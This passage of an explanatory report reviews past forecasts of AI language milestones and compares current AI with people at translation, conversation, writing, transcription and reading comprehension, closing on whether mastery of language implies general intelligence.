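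- **Translation with a "Rosetta Stone".** The system has to translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, using a single document that exists in both languages. The date was 2033. The closest well-known test uses Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, but it gives the model a grammar book, a word list and several hundred translated sentences. That is far more help than the milestone allows.

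### The repeat surveys

In early 2023 the 2016 respondents' forecasts looked good. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked the median answers against events and found that respondents had expected six milestones too early and six too late. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* gives them a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. The respondents did slightly better than someone who always answered 50%, who would score 0.25.

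A team led by Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and got 740 replies, all but 45 of them from new respondents. This table shows the median dates for the main language milestones. The 2016 dates differ from those above because Alexander did not use the paper's combined figures.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Alexander's verdict in early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
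| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | Met in 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | Met in 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | Met in 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Met in 2023 |
| Translate as well as an unskilled bilingual | 2023 | 2027 | Not met |
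| Handle telephone banking as well as a human operator | 2022 | 2027 | Not met |
| Read text aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 2027 | Not met |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | Not met |

ChatGPT came out about three months after the 2022 survey closed. The judges Alexander cites ruled that it met five of the milestones, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years. Respondents had also given future dates for things AI had already done. They expected AI to become good enough in 2027 to win the World Series of Poker, although a program called Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019.

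*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the next survey, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 respondents. The expected dates for the 32 milestones were on average one year earlier than in the 2022 survey. Because a year had also passed, the average expected wait had fallen by about two years. The most likely reason is ChatGPT's release between the two surveys.

### The MMLU forecasting contest

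The respondents' lack of forecasting experience and the loose wording of the milestones could both have caused these errors. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, launched a contest that avoided both problems. Skilled forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

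The forecasters' central estimate for the best MMLU score in June 2022 was 57.1%, but the actual best was 67.5%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). They missed by far more on MATH, a set of competition problems, where they expected 12.7% and the best system scored 50.3%. They badly underestimated progress on both tests even though they had an exact resolution criterion, a deadline less than a year away and a financial incentive to be right. On another of the four tests, which measured whether image classifiers could withstand deliberate interference, progress was slower than they expected.

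### The Kurzweil-Kapor wager

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice, and the nonprofit Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

Turing had left most of the details open, so the two men wrote their own. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews in total. The computer then has to pass two tests:

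1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank has to equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three people.

Suppose the judges give the computer ranks of 2, 3 and 4, for a median of 3, and the three people have medians of 4, 2 and 1. The computer passes the second test because it ties or beats two of the people, even though the third seemed more human.

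This is much harder than Turing's version because a judge with two hours can return to earlier answers, look for inconsistencies and teach the candidate something new. But the result also depends partly on luck. If a machine were indistinguishable from the people, its rank would be random, and it would finish in the top half only slightly more than half the time, counting ties. The rules require at least three trials in each session but do not specify how many the computer must pass.

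When the chatbot Eugene Goostman was in the news in 2014, Kurzweil found it lacking rather than claiming victory, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He published a transcript of a conversation with it and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

Kurzweil's Turing test bet is still open. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave him an 85% chance of winning, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Kurzweil was still naming 2029 in May 2026, according to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google*. He can win only through a formal trial, however good chatbots become in everyday use. The rules provide for a final trial in 2029.

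### How the forecasts scored

In this table, "too early" means that the forecast date came before the event, and "too late" means that the event came first.

| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: machines fool interrogators 30% of the time by about 2000 | First widely reported claim in 2014, much stronger results by 2025 | Too early |
| Turing, 1950: people speak freely of machines thinking by 2000 | No agreed measure | Undecidable |
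| Dostert, 1954: translation in important areas by 1957–59 | Output still needed human correction in 1962 | Too early |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no fully automatic high-quality translation in the foreseeable future | Held for decades | Right, though it had no end date |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no imaginable program could interpret "pen" correctly | Language models do so | Wrong |
| ALPAC, 1966: no machine translation of general scientific text in immediate prospect | None followed soon | Right |
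| 2016 survey: translation like an unskilled bilingual's by 2024 | Fluent translation between major languages by then | About right, but rarely tested as worded |
| 2016 survey: school essays by 2026 | ChatGPT, 2022–23 | Too late |
| 2016 survey: Putnam contest by 2050 | 2025 | Too late |
| 2016 survey: publishable theorems by about 2060 | AI proves them, mostly on problems that people pose | Too late for the proofs |
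| 2016 survey: "Rosetta Stone" translation by 2033 | No matching test known | Open |
| 2016 survey: bestseller by 2049 | None known | Open, and ambiguous as worded |
| MMLU contest, 2021: 57.1% by June 2022 | 67.5% | Too low |
| Kurzweil, 2002: Turing test by the end of 2029 | No formal pass yet | Open |

### Why the forecasts went wrong

Vague criteria make some forecasts impossible to score, and even careful judges can struggle with them. Alexander's own tables list the transcription of accented speech as achieved in one place and not achieved in another. But vagueness cannot explain the errors in forecasts that are clear enough to score. Dostert's forecast was wrong on any reasonable reading of "important areas", and the MMLU contest had an exact numerical target.

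Extrapolation from demonstrations fits the 1954 case well. Observers saw good translations and assumed that a bigger dictionary and more rules would produce more of them. Dostert also had a reason to encourage that belief, since Hutchins points out that the demonstration was meant to attract research money. The same explanation does not fit the later errors, which underestimated machines. In 2022, researchers gave distant dates for abilities that AI systems had already demonstrated. Bar-Hillel extrapolated from a method instead of a demonstration. Hand-written rules could not supply enough knowledge, and he took this as a limit on computers in general.

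There is better evidence that forecasters misjudge which tasks are hard. In both 2016 and 2022, the first milestone researchers expected AI to reach was beating the best human players of Angry Birds, a phone game about knocking down towers with a catapult. In 2016 they expected this to take about three years, but AI had still not done it in 2023. They expected the Putnam math contest to take about 34 years, and it took nine. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents to the 2022 survey expected AI to master the tasks and the actual order. Respondents may have judged a task's difficulty by how few people can do it, which is a poor guide when a system can learn from vast amounts of text and practice on problems whose answers a program can check.

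Many respondents may also have had no real forecast in mind. Alexander suggests that they gave a wait that sounded reasonable, about three years for an easy task, five to ten for a medium one and fifty for a hard one. If respondents had fixed dates in mind, their predicted dates would have stayed the same between 2016 and 2022, whereas stock waits would have moved them by six years. The median shift was three years, which partly supports his suggestion. Someone who always answers "about seven years" looks accurate when the event happens seven years later, as it did with school essays, but the same answer given six years later is badly wrong. The 2016 survey's accuracy was therefore probably partly luck.

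## How AI compares with people at language tasks today

Language models can pass as human in short text chats. On general text in several major languages, the best models match or beat the professional translators in published tests. People are still ahead in some smaller languages and in specialist terminology.

Most studies with a human baseline tested models from 2024 to mid-2026, and the strongest models of December 2026 are newer than any of those. These newer models may no longer have the weaknesses found in older ones, but they have probably kept the strengths.

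### Translation in the 2025 WMT evaluation

The most thorough comparisons come from WMT, the annual competition whose 2017 test set Microsoft used for its parity claim. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings for 16 language pairs. The 2025 evaluation avoided most of the faults in Microsoft's test. All the texts were originally written in the source language, professional translators produced the human versions, and professional annotators judged translations of whole documents.

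The organizers also made the test harder than in earlier years. They used a program to estimate, from the source text alone, how difficult each document would be for a machine, and kept the hardest news articles, social media threads and speech transcripts. The English news texts were all opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than event reports.

For most pairs, annotators marked each error as minor or major and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. These are the results for the 13 pairs that had both this kind of score and a human translation:

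| Language pair | Human translation | Best AI system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | +12.9 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | +7.9 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | +6.3 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | +5.5 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | +4.2 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | +3.0 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | +2.8 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | +2.3 |
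| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | +0.2 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | −1.5 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, though the one for Maasai means little because both translations were nearly worthless. Two more language pairs were scored with a different method. Human translators did better from Japanese to Chinese and tied with the best AI systems from English to Korean. In total, the best AI system beat the human translation in nine of 15 pairs and lost in five. The best system was usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025.

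The human translations were not the best that people can do. Kocmi and colleagues note that professionals prepared them without the checking that a sworn or published translation gets. The English–Russian one came tenth, behind nine AI systems, which suggests that the human translation was weak as well as that the systems were strong. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of how errors in human translations distort automatic scoring, examined nine sets of human translations from the 2022 to 2024 competitions. The share of passages with at least one marked error ranged from 18.6% to 86.7%.

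The ratings have weaknesses too. On passages that every annotator for a language scored, the correlation between their scores was only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, and a single annotator rated all the translations from English into Czech. A translation researcher who reviewed the Serbian annotations found invented words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. A lead of two or three points in one language is therefore weak evidence, but nine wins in 15 language pairs are harder to attribute to rating errors because each language had different annotators.

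In most languages, fiction scored higher than news, social media or speech. The best system's translation of an amateur English story scored 98.4 in Japanese and 98.3 in Chinese. This is poor evidence that AI matches literary translators, because annotators who look for errors can give nearly full marks to a correct translation that has lost the author's voice.

The results fit a trend of human translations ranking lower against AI systems. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human translations were in the top group for seven of 11 language pairs in the 2024 competition. In 2025, they were in the top group for six of 15. In a separate set of WMT ratings based on error annotation, human translations came first in five of six pairs in 2022 and 2023, but between second and ninth in 2024, according to *REBEAL*.

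### Translation in the 2026 WMT evaluation

Human translators ranked first again in 2026. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results for 16 language pairs from the ratings the organizers had released. Human translation from scratch led all 44 entries, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

This is less of a reversal than it seems. Only six of the 16 language pairs had human translations. Three of the six were English into Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, where people had also won in 2025. There were none for English into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, where AI had won that year. Annotators also scored different sets of passages for different entries, so Kanojia and colleagues treat the overall ranking as descriptive only.

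The ranking also depends on how the scores are averaged. Each spoken document counts as one passage, while a document of software text can contain up to 37, so averaging over passages gives software a lot of weight and averaging over documents gives speech most of the weight. Human translation from scratch came first either way, but human post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's draft, came eighth by passages and second by documents.

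Kanojia and colleagues also had their own entry, which allows a fairer comparison. They had seven AI models translate the test documents, then used automatic quality scores to pick one version of each. On the 1,363 passages that also had a human translation from scratch, their entry averaged 78.0 and the human translation averaged 83.7.

Much of that gap arose because the automatic scores often favored small, openly available translation models. Annotators rated those picks 14 to 17 points below the leading systems. When the method picked GPT-5.5 or Gemini, the entry scored within about two points of the leaders. Kanojia and colleagues estimate that using only those two models would have raised their overall score from about 76 to 81. The same gain on the passages with human translations would have nearly closed the gap, so the best models and the professionals were probably close in these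 six pairs. This is a rough inference, because the estimate covers all 16 pairs.

Pictures and video made translation harder. Some documents came with a screenshot or video, and annotators judged the translation against it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with a screenshot or video.

Automatic scoring gives different results, and they deserve less trust. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that ranked human post-editing first on average but placed human translation from scratch mid-table, with an average rank of 13.3. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system trained using similar automatic scores, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human annotators usually preferred Gemini. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the Canadian company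 Cohere, warns that the older automatic measures no longer agree well with human judgments.

### Translation at work

Commercial translation covers more kinds of text than WMT does. A study described in Search Engine Journal compared professionals with AI on 774 pieces of text in English-to-Chinese localization, which means adapting text for a market as well as translating it. Some of the tasks involved writing new copy. The companies behind the study, EC Innovations and Jademond Digital, both sell related services, and the article's author is a partner in Jademond Digital.

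The study tested 15 ways of working. One used a human professional, seven used unedited output from AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen and Google Translate, and seven used the same systems' output after a professional had edited it. Professional localizers who were native Chinese speakers scored the results without knowing where they came from.

| Type of text | Human professional | Rank of 15 | Best score |
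|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 76.9 | 1 | 76.9 |
| Search-engine text | 74.1 | 1 | 74.1 |
| Technical | 64.8 | 7 | 79.6 |
| App and website interface | 63.0 | 7 | 73.1 |
| User-generated | 64.8 | 9 | 75.9 |
| Marketing | 53.7 | 10 | 75.9 |

AI drafts edited by a person scored highest on the four types of text where the professionals lost. Some unedited AI output also beat the professionals, including Qwen's on technical text (70.4) and Gemini's on user-generated text (67.6). But ChatGPT's marketing copy scored 3.7 points lower after a professional edited it. EC Innovations suggests that professionals over-correct informal copy and make it too formal.

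The 774 texts are split among 15 ways of working and six types of text, so each score is based on fewer than nine texts on average. The professionals' lead of 2.8 points on search-engine text could easily be chance. Their 22-point deficit in marketing is harder to dismiss, but it comes from one language pair and from companies with a stake in the result.

AI translations of encyclopedia articles still need human correction. The Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss nonprofit, has used AI to help translate more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Its founder, John Zimmerman, studied 119 of them in ten language pairs, which had taken about nine hours of work each. The Swedish outlet Realtid reports that the translators changed 27% of the machine's text before publication. Three quarters of the corrections fixed errors the AI had introduced, and 5% to 6% of the errors changed the meaning. Zimmerman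 concluded that such texts cannot be published without review.

The study had no human baseline, so it cannot show whether AI drafts need more correction than people's first drafts, which an editor might also change a good deal. But the errors that altered the meaning matter even if they are few, and fluent writing makes them harder to spot. Realtid describes a medical text in which an AI system changed "μ" (micro) to "milli", which multiplied a dose by a thousand.

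Specialist terms are a general weak point in AI translation. The organizers of a WMT (2026) terminology task describe general translation as nearly human for languages with plenty of training text, but consider scientific, technical and legal translation far from solved. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) describes a contest in which teams had to correct translations of English–Turkish scientific texts using a glossary of approved terms. A small model trained for the job beat GPT-5.2, but the models were still much worse than human experts at following expert terminology. A translator who uses the wrong term in a contract or a patent can make the document useless even if every sentence reads well.

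### Conversation

The best-known result on conversation comes from a Turing test that Jones and Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the human. The 284 participants were students at the university and online workers. If a system were indistinguishable from a person, judges would choose it as the human half the time.

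| System | Share of games in which judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to act like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without it, judges picked the real person over GPT-4.5 about two times in three. The model could already imitate a person well, but judges noticed that it wrote like an assistant by default.

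With the persona, GPT-4.5 clearly surpassed the human benchmark on this measure, and even without it the model exceeded the 30% Turing had forecast. But the test was short, and most judges had time for only a few exchanges. It is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do in a two-hour interview like the one in Kurzweil's bet.

The test also does not show that GPT-4.5 converses better than people, since a vague or lazy answer can seem more human than a helpful one. To compare conversational quality, researchers would have to ask which partner was more interesting, more helpful or better at noticing a misunderstanding.

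### Writing

Judgments of AI writing depend heavily on who reads it. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery gave non-expert readers poems by ten well-known poets, such as Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath, and poems ChatGPT wrote in those poets' styles. Readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another group rated the poems on qualities such as rhythm and beauty, and scored the AI poems higher on average.

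The model was GPT-3.5, which was already old, so better models would probably do at least as well with the same readers. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers thought the human poems were written by a machine because they were difficult. Poems that improve with rereading are also at a disadvantage in an online survey where people read them only once.

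Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon compared AI with trained writers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Three AI systems (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and writers from graduate creative writing programs wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Expert and lay readers then chose one passage from each pair without knowing who had written either.

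When the AI systems worked from ordinary instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing for both its quality and its likeness to the author's style. Lay readers' preferences were mixed. After the team trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages on both counts, much more clearly for style than for quality.

The extra training largely removed an ordinary chatbot's recognizable manner, so the experts' preference for human prose did not reflect a fixed limit on what a language model could write. The result is still narrow. Imitating a known author for a page is easier to compare with human work than inventing characters and a plot and keeping them consistent over 300 pages. The training also required whole books by the author being imitated.

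AI has met lay readers' standards for short poems. Experts' opinion of its prose depends on how the developers trained the model. Neither the poetry experiment nor the prose experiment tested a whole novel.

### Speech transcription

Researchers measure transcription by word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. In 2016 Microsoft reported that its system had an error rate of 5.8% on recorded telephone conversations, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. The next year IBM had people transcribe the same recordings more carefully and measured a human error rate of 5.1%, so the claim of parity depended on how carefully the people transcribed.

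Recordings from everyday life are harder for AI. For the 2025 WMT test, the organizers transcribed clips from YouTube videos with Whisper, a widely used OpenAI model. Whisper sometimes invented text and almost never punctuated Japanese. Speech was the hardest material to translate overall, and Kocmi and colleagues think transcription errors were the likely reason. The best translation into Estonian scored 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction.

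AI roughly matched professional transcribers on clear telephone speech years ago. The WMT scores show how transcription errors carry over into later steps, but they do not compare Whisper with human transcribers. They therefore do not show how AI compares with professionals on noisy recordings, strong accents or several people talking at once.

### Reading comprehension

Garden-path sentences mislead readers at first. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most people at first take "the deer" to be what the man hunted, and only "ran" shows that "the deer" starts a new clause. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave people and 31 language models such sentences, each followed by a question such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" The correct answer was no, because the sentence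 does not say what he hunted.

The human participants were native English speakers. They saw one word at a time, each for 0.4 seconds, and could not look back. They then had five seconds to answer, and late answers counted as wrong. The models had the whole sentence in their input. The researchers ran GPT-5 at two settings, one of which allowed more intermediate reasoning before it answered.

| Garden-path sentence | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
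|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13% | 32% | 87% |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | 19% | 45% | 81% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | 30% | 45% | 92% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | 42% | 65% | 94% |
| Average | 26% | 47% | about 88% |

Each row shows the average for all sentences of that type. The high-effort figures are the low-effort scores plus the gains that Amouyal and colleagues report.

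On garden-path sentences, GPT-5 beat people even at low reasoning effort, but it scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. This suggests the sentences misled it in much the same way they misled people. Most of these errors disappeared when it reasoned more. Earlier reports that language models fail on such sentences may therefore reflect the models' settings more than a lasting limit.

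People normally read at their own pace and can go back when a sentence stops making sense. With those advantages, they would probably have scored much higher than 26%. The experiment shows that GPT-5 surpasses people who read under pressure, but not that it understands difficult sentences better than a careful reader.

The experiment also included three other kinds of difficult sentence. One kind nests clauses inside one another, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." People were right about 32% of the time on these, while GPT-5 was right 98% of the time, even at low effort. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that such sentences strain human memory, which matters less for a model that can process every word at once.

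*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) used simpler sentences and found the opposite. It compared 40 native speakers of each of 12 languages with 40 runs each of GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 on questions about short scenarios. In one scenario, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy.

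People answered between 94% and 98% of the questions correctly in every language. The models did significantly worse in 34 of the 36 comparisons. The other two, GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian, showed no significant difference.

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
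| Arabic | 95% | 77% | 79% | 74% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

The two studies' results are compatible. Amouyal and colleagues chose sentences that people find unusually hard and gave them limited time, while Moskvina and colleagues used sentences that nearly everyone understands. The models also differed. GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-5 did better on garden-path sentences when it reasoned, which is a good reason to expect newer models to do better on the simpler sentences too, but only repeating the experiment could show whether they have reached 94% in Greek or Japanese.

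### Languages with little written text

Most of the world's languages have far less digital text than English, and AI performance on them varies widely. In the 2025 WMT evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the human translation in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, but almost ten points below it in Icelandic.

AI translations into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, were largely unusable. Systems often wrote Swahili instead, an unrelated language that many Maasai people also speak. Even the human translation scored below 10 out of 100, and the annotators' scores correlated at only 0.17. The human translation, the ratings or both were therefore probably faulty, so the test cannot show how far AI is from a competent Maasai translator.

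AI systems also replace other languages with a better-documented neighbor. Many systems that should have produced Egyptian Arabic wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that dominates in print. In the 2026 evaluation, Kanojia and colleagues checked the 3,277 translations that their first selection method picked and found about 145 in the wrong language. Most were in Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Standard quality scores had ranked fluent Russian above correct Kazakh, so an automatic evaluation could easily have missed the error.

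Stronger models write in the wrong language less often. Once Kanojia and colleagues penalized output in the wrong language, their method picked GPT-5.5 or Gemini for nearly all the Armenian passages and most of the Kazakh ones. Annotators then gave the Armenian translations an average score of 81.0, the highest of the 16 language pairs. Neither language had a human translation for comparison.

A model can be good at translation and bad at grammar, or the reverse. RWS (2026), a British company that sells language and AI services, announced grammar test results in August for 70 models in 30 languages. Linguists wrote 100 tricky sentences for each language, half with deliberate errors, and the models had to mark each one correct or incorrect. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was best overall. Grok 4.20 led in Fijian, where GPT-5.5 scored below the 50% expected from guessing and Meta's Muse Spark scored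 23%.

A score of 23% on 100 yes-or-no questions is far too low to be bad luck. Muse Spark's answers must have depended on some real feature of the Fijian sentences, but in the wrong way, perhaps because it treated unusual but correct sentences as errors. RWS gives no human scores, so these results only show differences between models. Ordinary speakers might also fail on sentences that linguists designed to be tricky.

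GPT-5.5, which did badly on Fijian grammar, was the best overall at translation in the same benchmark. Each model translated a sentence from English into another language and back, and a panel of AI judges checked whether the result kept the original meaning. This method can overstate a model's ability, because the model may write clumsy Fijian that it can still translate back. RWS also reports that translation quality in less-resourced languages roughly doubled across the models it tested.

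The most obvious cause of poor performance is scarce data, since developers cannot collect trillions of words of Maasai. When a related or neighboring language has much more text, the model can write in that language instead. Models can also use the wrong script. Serbian uses the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and when the WMT organizers asked for Cyrillic, the small model Llama-3.1-8B wrote almost everything in Latin letters, probably because more Serbian training text is in Latin script.

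Tokenization adds to the problem because tokens are common strings of characters. Frequent English words get one token each, while words in a rare language or script are split into many. According to RWS, the least efficient tokenizers use more than ten times as many tokens for some languages, such as Khmer, as for English. The same text then costs more to process and takes up more of the model's limited input, and each token carries less meaning.

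The amount of text available and the script do not fully explain why models do better in some languages than in others. All three models in Moskvina and colleagues' test did worst in Japanese, which has an enormous amount of written text, and none did best in English, which has the most. Accuracy was higher in languages whose vocabulary is close to that of Spanish, and the number of speakers mattered more for languages in non-Latin scripts. With only 12 languages, the researchers could not fully separate these influences.

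### Results by task

| Task | Human bar | Has AI met it? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating general text between major languages | Professional translators | Yes in most pairs tested in 2025, but people led in 2026 on a smaller set of pairs | Strong that the two are close, weaker on which is ahead |
| Translating specialist terminology | Human experts | No | Moderate, with models up to GPT-5.2 |
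| Passing as human in a five-minute chat | Ordinary people | Yes, with a suitable persona | Strong for short chats |
| Writing short poems for lay readers | Well-known poets | Yes | Moderate, from single readings of short texts |
| Writing literary passages for expert readers | Trained creative writers | Only after extra training on an author's books | Moderate, from one study |
| Transcribing clear telephone speech | Professional transcribers | Roughly | Moderate, and the human score varies with care |
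| Answering questions on misleading sentences | Native speakers under time pressure | Yes | Strong for that bar, weak for careful readers |
| Understanding simple scenarios in 12 languages | Native speakers | Not in 34 of 36 comparisons | Strong for models of 2024 and early 2025, weak for newer ones |
| Translating into less-resourced languages | Professional translators | Yes in Bhojpuri, no in Icelandic and Estonian | Moderate, and very weak for Maasai |
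| Judging grammar in less-resourced languages | No measured human score | Unknown | Shows only differences between models |

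## Whether using language well requires general intelligence

A system can write fluent, grammatical text while knowing little and reasoning badly, but using language well on any subject and for any purpose takes much more. Many AI researchers have assumed that any machine able to do this would also have general intelligence.

A problem is called AI-complete if solving it would amount to artificial general intelligence. *AI-Complete*, by Alex_Altair and Costanza R, credits the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining the term by analogy with "NP-complete", which describes a class of hard computing problems. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. The analogy is loose, since mathematicians can prove that a problem is NP-complete, whereas people usually call a problem AI-complete because it seems to need broad knowledge. Course notes from the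 University of Rochester claim that anyone who has solved language understanding has "also solved the problem of thinking".

The argument has three steps:

1. Unrestricted use of language calls for knowledge and reasoning about any subject.
2. An AI system matches people at unrestricted use of language.
3. Therefore, the system has human-level knowledge and reasoning.

People talk about everything from tax law to a friend's motives, and a useful reply usually requires some knowledge of the subject. Even a short sentence can require knowledge of the world, as in Bar-Hillel's example "The box was in the pen," where "pen" means an enclosure. But a system that seems to use language well may still lack general intelligence, because it may find the right replies by a shortcut, the tests it has passed may cover too little of language, and some human abilities may never show up in text.

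### Winograd schemas and shortcuts

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he hoped no system could pass without common sense. It builds on an example by Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Readers can tell who is meant without effort because they know why a council might refuse a permit.

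*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains the rules for such pairs, called Winograd schemas. The two sentences differ by only a word or two, which changes what the pronoun refers to. Simple word associations must not reveal the answer. The rules exclude a sentence about a racecar that passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right only half the time. People score about 95%.

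Early systems did little better than guessing. In the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six entries scored 58% on 60 related pronoun problems. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance score on the original set was 57.1%, in 2018. Kocijan reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November.

The successful systems were language models trained on large amounts of text, often with extra training on similar sentences. They did not contain a database of common sense. A model can solve a schema by replacing the pronoun with each candidate and comparing the probabilities of the two resulting sentences.

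The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned in 2011 that the test would attract clever techniques that beat it without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the test, now agree that success on it does not establish common sense. Some of the test's sentences broke its rules. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired, and a program could guess the answer because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. Other researchers found that scores dropped significantly when they corrected for such flaws, lenient scoring and leaked answers.

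Word associations alone cannot explain the 2019 result, though. Researchers identified 37 of the 273 sentences as solvable by association. The system answered 246 sentences correctly (90.1%), so even if it got all 37 right, it also solved 209 of the other 236 (89%).

The result is stronger evidence against the test than against the idea that unrestricted language use requires broad knowledge. A fixed format with two possible answers allows many shortcuts. In open conversation, a shortcut would have to work on every subject, including ones the designers never thought of. A large enough collection of such shortcuts would be hard to distinguish from knowledge.

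### The narrowness of the tests AI has passed

No one has shown that an AI system matches people at unrestricted language use. AI has passed as human in five-minute chats, matched professionals at translating general text in some languages, and pleased lay readers with short poems. People also use language to negotiate a contract over several months, comfort a friend whose history they know, and teach a class that has stopped listening.

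Defenders of the argument can reply that every test is limited, and that we credit people with a command of language after hearing them say very little. But we know from experience which abilities go together in people. Someone who can explain a recipe clearly can almost certainly follow a simple story. AI systems combine abilities differently, so a short test tells us less about what else they can do.

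### Abilities that text does not exercise

A system could master written language completely and still lack other abilities. It could write excellent instructions for riding a bicycle without being able to ride one. The same goes for recognizing a face, threading a needle or noticing that an engine sounds wrong.

The argument can withstand this objection if its conclusion covers only knowledge and reasoning, not perception and movement. But that conclusion would not establish general intelligence under any definition that includes physical skills.

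Equal performance in conversation also doesn't prove equal reasoning, because a model may remember an answer that a person has to work out.

### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) divides language ability into two kinds. Formal competence is command of a language's rules and patterns. In "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", for example, the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and working out what other people think and want. Someone who shouts "Water!" may be dying of thirst, warning a hiker about a hidden stream or complaining to a waiter, and the listener cannot work out which from the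 grammar.

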